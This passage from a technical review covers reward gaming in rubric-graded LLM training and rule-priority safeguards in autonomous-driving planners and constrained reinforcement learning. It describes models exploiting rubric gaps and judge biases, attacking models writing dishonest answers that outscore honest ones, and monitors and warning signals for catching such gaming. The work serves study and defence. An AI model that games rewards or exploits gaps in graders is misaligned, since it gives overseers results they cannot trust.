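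Almost all of these figures come from single training runs. Only the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine was trained twice with the same set-up, which used 50% dropout. One run scored 26.2 and the other 23.1, about the same as the full rubric. That 3-point difference is as large as any medical gain in the table. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance.

Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, so when dropout removes one copy, a shortcut can still earn reward from the other. Dropout at 50% removes both copies about a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a whole, which removes both copies half the time. This scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six comparisons. But the 2.8-point gain was again for the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, and an earlier pair of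 runs favored ordinary dropout by 1.1 points.

Dropout also has a limit that more runs can't remove. Yang and colleagues show that dropping criteria at random only shrinks the average difference between answers, before GRPO rescales the scores within each group. In the paracetamol example, the dangerous answer leads by 2 points under the full rubric. If training drops one of the four criteria at random, its lead becomes −1, −1, 2 or 6, which averages 1.5. Dropout makes the reward for any one criterion less reliable, which may delay a shortcut, but it doesn't add a missing criterion or give a prohibition more weight.

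### Attacking rubrics before training

Developers can also look for gaps in rubrics before training begins. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics that eleven language models had written for questions that demanded an answer the supplied evidence couldn't support. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence included no prevention trials. One model's rubric treated the lack of trials as zero probability, so an answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that no probability could be estimated scored 36.

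In each test, an attacking model read the rubric and wrote an answer meant to score as high as possible. The attack succeeded if the answer scored at least as high as an honest one and a checking model found that the answer broke the task's rules on honest claims. Attacks succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on which model had written the rubric. They succeeded on 36% to 98% of 45 especially hard tasks, chosen because attacks had already worked against at least two of three reference models.

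Telling the rubric writers to reward faithful use of the evidence helped only partly. For the three models Qin and colleagues tested this way, between 22% and 49% of attacks on the hard tasks still succeeded. No attack succeeded against rubrics based on the task's own list of permitted and prohibited claims, but a developer would first have to write such a list.

The measured success rates depend heavily on the checking model. The researchers took 45 attacks on one model's rubrics, kept their scores fixed and changed only the checker. The success rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. The attacker could read the rubric, whereas a model in training usually has to discover gaps through trial and error. A successful attack therefore shows that the rubric has a gap, but training might not find it.

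*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced RubricArmor, a method that uses such attacks to repair rubrics. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. After a second model confirms the defect, a third revises the rubric so that the answer loses points. The cycle repeats up to seven times. In one example, an answer that correctly named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia got full marks until the repaired rubric also checked the location.

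Rubrics repaired by RubricArmor picked the better of two answers in 77.1% of test cases, compared with 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. When the researchers trained three models on rubrics from each method, RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. It also led in every comparison that corrected for answer length or style, which suggests that the models weren't simply writing longer answers.

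Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of less gaming, and their main experiments don't measure how often the trained models exploited the rubric. The method also needs many model calls per rubric. If the second model wrongly confirms a defect, the revised rubric may penalize good answers.

### Warning signals

If developers can't prevent gaming, they can try to stop training before it does much damage. The training judge's score is little help, because in Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs it peaked at or near the end even when the panel's score had already begun to fall. They propose a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, have it write ten answers to each question, and calculate

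$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) that the model assigns to the same answer, without or with the rubric in its prompt. $\Delta$ is normally negative. It approaches zero as the model learns to answer as it would if it could read the rubric.

In all four main runs, $\Delta$ closely followed the panel's rubric score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of it. Using $\Delta$ to decide when to stop training had only a small practical benefit, though. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping when the training judge's score peaked would have lost 0.45 to 1.81 points out of 100 on the panel's score, compared with at most 0.13 when stopping at the peak of $\Delta$.

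This signal can't detect gaps in the rubric because it measures only how closely the model follows the rubric. Under the strong judge, $\Delta$ kept improving until the end of training, but the panel preferred the original model's answers when judging without the rubric.

Wang and colleagues, who built CHERRL, also developed an AI agent that looks for gaming in training logs by comparing answers from different stages. The agent could see the total reward but not its two parts. It detected gaming in all six CHERRL runs where gaming occurred, and its estimates of when gaming began were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each stage separately missed three of the six. The researchers didn't report results for the two runs without gaming, so the agent's false-alarm rate is unknown. Each run also had only one planted bias, while a real judge may have several that a model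 exploits together.

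## Priorities, gates and limits as safeguards

A designer who can't find every gap in a graded score can still restrict how its parts trade off. For example, they can rank the rules, set the score to zero after a serious failure, or limit the average violation. They can also judge the system with a separate check that isn't used in training.

### Ranking the rules

In a weighted sum, enough progress and comfort can make up for a collision. Minimum-violation planning prevents this by ranking the rules and looking for the plan that does least damage to the most important ones. Censi and colleagues call a set of ranked rules a rulebook. For any two rules, the designer can rank one above the other, rank them equally or leave their order open. Let $r(x)$ be how badly outcome $x$ breaks rule $r$. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if

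$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ some higher-ranked rule } r' \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y).$$

In other words, $x$ may do worse than $y$ on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. If the designer puts all the rules in a strict order, outcomes are sorted lexicographically, like words in a dictionary. The top rule decides, and the next rule matters only if there is a tie. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) notes that a weighted sum corresponds to the opposite case, in which all rules have equal rank.

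In an example from Censi and colleagues, a car meets an obstacle and has four possible paths.

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Leaves its lane | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c | No | Yes | No | Third shortest |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

Not being blocked is the most important rule and keeping the path short is the least important. Lane keeping and clearance sit between them, and neither is ranked above the other. Path a is the worst because it is the only one that breaks the top rule. Path c beats path d because they differ only in length and c is shorter. Paths b and c are not comparable, because each breaks a rule that the other keeps and no more important rule separates them, so the planner may choose either. If the designer ranks clearance above lane keeping, the order from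 best to worst is c, d, b, a. If lane keeping ranks higher, the order is b, c, d, a.

Censi and colleagues let a designer refine a rulebook in three ways: by settling an open order like this one, by merging rules of equal rank into one (for instance with a weighted sum), or by adding a new rule below all the others. They prove that none of these operations reverses an existing strict preference between two outcomes, so a regulator could publish a basic rulebook and manufacturers could add detail without overturning it. Repairing a gap is harder, because if a car exploits the absence of an important safety rule, the new rule has to go near the top, where it can reverse preferences that the regulator had already settled.

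Ranking rules also doesn't remove the need for weights, because rules of equal rank can still trade off against each other. Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups, or roughly 17 per group. In one experiment, they added a penalty for turning to a penalty for changing lanes too close to an intersection, and the car's path depended on their relative weights.

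### When a millimetre decides

Strict ranking works best when ties are common, as they are for rules that score only 0 or 1. Continuous scores almost never tie. Suppose clearance from pedestrians is the top rule. Plan A passes a pedestrian 0.100 metres too close and keeps every other rule. Plan B passes 0.099 metres too close, speeds, crosses the centre line and brakes violently. Plan B still ranks higher because it passes one millimetre farther from the pedestrian.

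Xiao and colleagues originally compared plans only by the most important rules each plan broke, so less important rules couldn't settle a tie. A longer version of their paper does use less important rules to settle ties, but it describes equal scores as "very unlikely".

In one test by Xiao and colleagues, a hand-drawn path past a parked car scored 0.01 for coming too close to a moving vehicle and 0.025 for leaving its lane. They rejected it because they found another path that kept the clearance rule. That path scored 0.028 for lane keeping and 0.742 for driving too slowly, on a scale where 1 means driving at the car's lowest possible speed throughout. Whether this is a good trade depends on how serious a clearance breach of 0.01 is, which the ranking ignores. They acknowledge that rejecting a path whenever a slightly better one exists could fail too many paths, and suggest adding a "provisional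 pass".

Uncertainty makes the problem worse. If the top rule is to minimize the expected number of collisions, almost every action changes that number slightly. Driving at 30 km/h is a little safer than driving at 31, and staying parked is safer still. Under a strict ranking, the rule about reaching the destination might never affect what the car does.

Treating small differences as ties, for instance by ignoring clearance differences below 1 centimetre, can let a breach grow if a planner repeatedly compares its current plan with a new one. Each time, it could switch to a plan that is slightly faster but passes 9 millimetres closer to the pedestrian. After 100 switches the car would pass 90 centimetres closer, although every comparison counted as a tie. The planner can avoid this drift by first finding the smallest possible breach and then allowing at most 1 centimetre more while it optimizes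 the other rules. It will probably use most of that centimetre.

Halder and colleagues use coarser scores instead. They round each violation to one of a limited number of levels and combine the levels into a single number. With three rules and levels $q_1, q_2, q_3$ from 0 to 7, for example, the number could be

$$64\,q_1 + 8\,q_2 + q_3.$$

Each level of violation of the top rule adds 64 to the penalty, while the worst possible violations of the other two rules together add 56 + 7 = 63. The less important rules can therefore never outweigh the top one, but they decide between plans A and B if both plans' breaches of the top rule round to the same level.

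Rounding also solves a mathematical problem. Halder and colleagues note that a single number can't in general represent a strict ranking of continuous scores. Each possible score on the top rule would need its own interval of numbers, to leave room for different scores on the second rule. These intervals couldn't overlap, so each would contain a fraction that no other interval contains. This is impossible because there are uncountably many possible scores and only countably many fractions.

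However, rounding creates new thresholds. If one level ends at 0.10 metres, breaches of 0.0999 and 0.1001 metres fall into different levels, and the other rules again have no influence. A car can also move closer to the pedestrian within a level without changing its score. Halder and colleagues use levels of unequal width, so a designer could make levels narrow where small differences matter most.

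### Two planners that use priorities

Xiao and colleagues' 2021 method sorts the rules into ranked groups. It first searches for a trajectory that keeps every rule. If it finds none, it lets the car break the rules in the lowest group, then those in the second-lowest group, then those in both, and so on up the ranking. The objective adds weighted squared violations of the relaxed rules to the effort of steering and changing speed. The weights therefore affect how far the car breaks the rules that the ranking allows it to break.

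In the test with the parked car, the method's first solution was to stop behind it. This broke only the minimum speed limit, the lowest-ranked rule, so no other trajectory was better under the ranking. Xiao and colleagues considered this undesirable and relaxed the lane-keeping rule by hand so that the car would drive around. The ranking had worked correctly, but it couldn't make up for a missing rule. The researchers note that a "reach goal" rule ranked above lane keeping would have ruled out the stop.

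The method was also slow. Planning a whole trajectory in advance took roughly 30 to 50 seconds, judging by the paper's running times. A version that replanned during the drive took 0.9 seconds per step.

The 2026 planner by Hajieghrary and colleagues handles all priorities in one optimization, so it typically takes 28 milliseconds. Its four tiers are safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency. At each time step, every tier has a slack $s$, the amount by which the car may break that tier's rules. The penalty is the tier's weight times $s^2$, with weights of $10^8$, $10^5$, $10^2$ and 1, respectively.

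Hajieghrary and colleagues describe this as a bias towards important rules, not a guarantee. Since the safety weight is 1,000 times the regulatory weight, the planner will accept a safety slack of up to $\sqrt{1/1000} \approx 0.032$ to avoid a regulatory slack of 1. For the 3-metre buffer around other road users, where the planner measures the shortfall in square metres, this slack lets it come about 5 millimetres too close. For any two given options, *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) increases the separation between the weights until the weighted sum agrees with the ranking. No fixed weights work for every pair, because the difference on the top rule can be arbitrarily small.

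The tiers seemed to help. On 16 safety and traffic rules, the tiered planner's average compliance was 0.04 percentage points below that of the recorded human drivers. The gap was 0.91 points when all four weights were $10^4$ and 1.03 points when they were all $10^8$, so making every penalty stricter didn't help. These effects are small, though, and the 95% confidence interval for the tiered planner's result, from 1.07 points below the human drivers to 0.52 above, includes both of the other results.

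The shared slack creates a loophole, because only the largest violation in each tier adds to the penalty. If the car is 5 metres from its reference path, 3 metres more than the planner allows, the regulatory slack is 3, and the car can also exceed the speed limit by up to 3 metres per second (nearly 11 km/h) without further penalty. This is another form of shadowing. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that each slack tracks only the worst violation in its tier. They found that the planner's compliance with the speed limit was 2.3 points lower than the human drivers', mainly in scenes where the car strayed far from the human's path. The loophole may have contributed, although they attribute the difference to the car recovering from difficult situations.

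### Gates

A gate multiplies the graded score by a pass-or-fail factor, as NAVSIM does for collisions and for leaving the road. If the factor for failure is zero, no amount of progress or comfort can make up for a failure in the same run. With a milder factor such as 0.7, breaking the rule increases the total score if it raises the rest of the score by more than 43%, since 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43.

Even a factor of zero doesn't prevent trade-offs between runs. Suppose policy A never collides and scores 0.80 in every run. Policy B collides in 5% of its runs and scores 0.90 in the others, so it averages 0.855, and training would favor it. A collision removes only the score that the run would otherwise have earned, so the penalty is small for a car that is already doing badly. The rule-first reward machines described earlier address this by comparing the probability of keeping the rule before any other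 reward.

A gate also doesn't show by how much a plan passes. If driving closer to a pedestrian saves time, the best plan runs along the edge of the permitted region, where a small steering error is enough to break the rule. As with robustness, the designer can add a margin to cover such errors.

Like any yes-or-no score, a gate gives no credit for limiting the harm after a failure, and it can't rank candidates that all fail. Hajieghrary and colleagues compared their planner with one that generates 15 candidate plans and scores them with gates for collisions and leaving the road. The gated planner still left the road in 26% of the scenes. They attribute this to a problem with the route it had to follow, which a more complete map would fix. But whenever all 15 candidates leave the road, they all score zero, so the scores can't distinguish the one that stays closest to the road.

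A designer can restore this information by grading the failures separately:

$$
\text{score} =
\begin{cases}
q & \text{if the run passes,}\\
-v & \text{if it fails,}
\end{cases}
$$

where $q$ is the usual graded score between 0 and 1, and $v$ is a positive number that grows with the severity of the failure. Every passing run then beats every failing one, and braking before an unavoidable collision raises the score. But the size of $v$ still matters for averages. In the example above, policy B keeps its lead over policy A unless $v$ averages more than 1.1 in its collisions. The designer still has to decide how bad a collision is compared with slow progress.

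### Limits on average violation

A designer can set a limit on violations instead of penalizing each one. In constrained reinforcement learning, the system receives a reward and a separate cost for breaking rules. It looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward $V(\pi)$ whose expected total cost $C(\pi)$ is at most a limit $d$. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) call this the most widely adopted approach in safe reinforcement learning research.

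The usual way to train such a policy is the Lagrangian method. The system maximizes

$$V(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - d\big),$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$ is the current price of a violation. During training, the algorithm keeps adjusting this price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C(\pi) - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. If the average cost is above the limit, the price rises. If the cost is below the limit, the price falls, and the system pays more attention to reward. As long as breaking the rules brings extra reward, the cost therefore tends to rise again until it reaches the limit.

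The best policy also uses all of the allowed cost, unless the policy with the highest reward overall already meets the limit. Suppose the limit on average cost is 25. A careful policy has an average reward of 10 and a cost of 5, and a reckless one has a reward of 20 and a cost of 105. A system that chooses the reckless policy at random in 20% of its runs, and the careful one in the rest, has an average reward of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 and an average cost of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 105 = 25. Whenever a policy stays below the limit and another earns more reward at a cost above it, using the second policy in some runs raises the average reward, and its share can grow until the average cost reaches the limit.

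In this example, the system meets its limit on average but reaches more than four times the limit in one out of five runs. A designer can instead limit the average over the worst 10% of runs, a measure called conditional value-at-risk. Here that average is 105, so the mixed policy would fail. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions earlier work that combines this measure with the Lagrangian method. It adds that a single multiplier is poorly suited to limits that must hold in every state.

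A limit is also only as good as the cost formula. CRAX is a set of eight simulated robot tasks, and its cost for breaking the speed limit is the same however large the excess. If each step above the speed limit costs 1, a robot with a cost allowance of 25 can exceed it by any amount for an average of 25 steps per run. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost over 128 test runs is below 25, so a "safe" policy can break a rule in every run. None of the seven methods they tested was best across all tasks.

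Setting the limit to zero would remove the allowance, but the multiplier could then never fall, because violation scores can't be negative. A few accidental violations early in training could raise the multiplier so much that the system learns to avoid the task altogether.

Adjusting the multiplier is difficult even with a generous limit. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that its exact best response is all or nothing, because the objective changes linearly with $\lambda$ for a fixed policy. With a limit of 25, an average cost of 26 calls for the highest possible multiplier and an average cost of 24 calls for a multiplier of zero. Gradual updates avoid these jumps, but the multiplier can still oscillate during training. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) tries to reduce this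 oscillation with a technique from control engineering. Yu and colleagues' own method avoids the all-or-nothing response and met the limit on average cost in all six of their test settings, though an average can't show how bad the worst runs were.

### Checks outside the optimization

A separate check can detect gaming only if it differs from the score that the system optimizes. Xiao and colleagues' pass-or-fail test accepts a trajectory if a search finds nothing better under the same ranking of rules. The test can reveal that a planner overlooked a better option, but not that a rule is missing, so it would pass the car that stopped behind the parked vehicle.

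Hajieghrary and colleagues use a more independent check, a separate evaluator that produced the compliance scores. Their planner works with simplified versions of the rules and measures the distance between two vehicles' centres. The evaluator measures the distance between the vehicles' corners and also covers the 12 rules that the planner leaves out.

When a check and a score disagree, either could be wrong. Two of the evaluator's 25 rules measure how far the car is from the human driver's path, so the recorded human scores 100% on both. The planner scored 10.1 points lower on average, partly because it sometimes chose a different but equally acceptable path. On all 25 rules, the planner did worse than the human in 44 of the 150 scenes and better in 32, with differences of up to half a point counted as draws. On the 16 safety and traffic rules alone, it did worse in 30 and better in 34.

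A check can also become a target without being part of the reward. Suppose every version of a policy games a rule, and each version has a 5% chance of passing the check anyway. If the developer retrains until one passes, the chance that this happens within 20 attempts is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The teams that adjusted their driving rewards until the car drove acceptably were selecting in a similar way, with their own judgment as the check.

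Selection affects graded checks too. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions and keeps the one with the highest score on the check. If true quality and the check's errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, on average half of the winner's lead over a typical version is due to error. The winner is still probably better than most of the others, but its lead in quality is smaller than its lead in score.

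Developers can use a check to choose between versions, as long as they measure the final choice with another, unused check. They should also record how many versions they tried, since a pass on the first attempt is much stronger evidence than a pass on the twentieth. If a check reveals a missing rule, adding that rule to the score may fix the problem, but the check is then no longer independent for that rule. For example, NAVSIM's second version includes a score for driving direction, which is a useful check on a planner trained with the original score but not on one trained with the second version.
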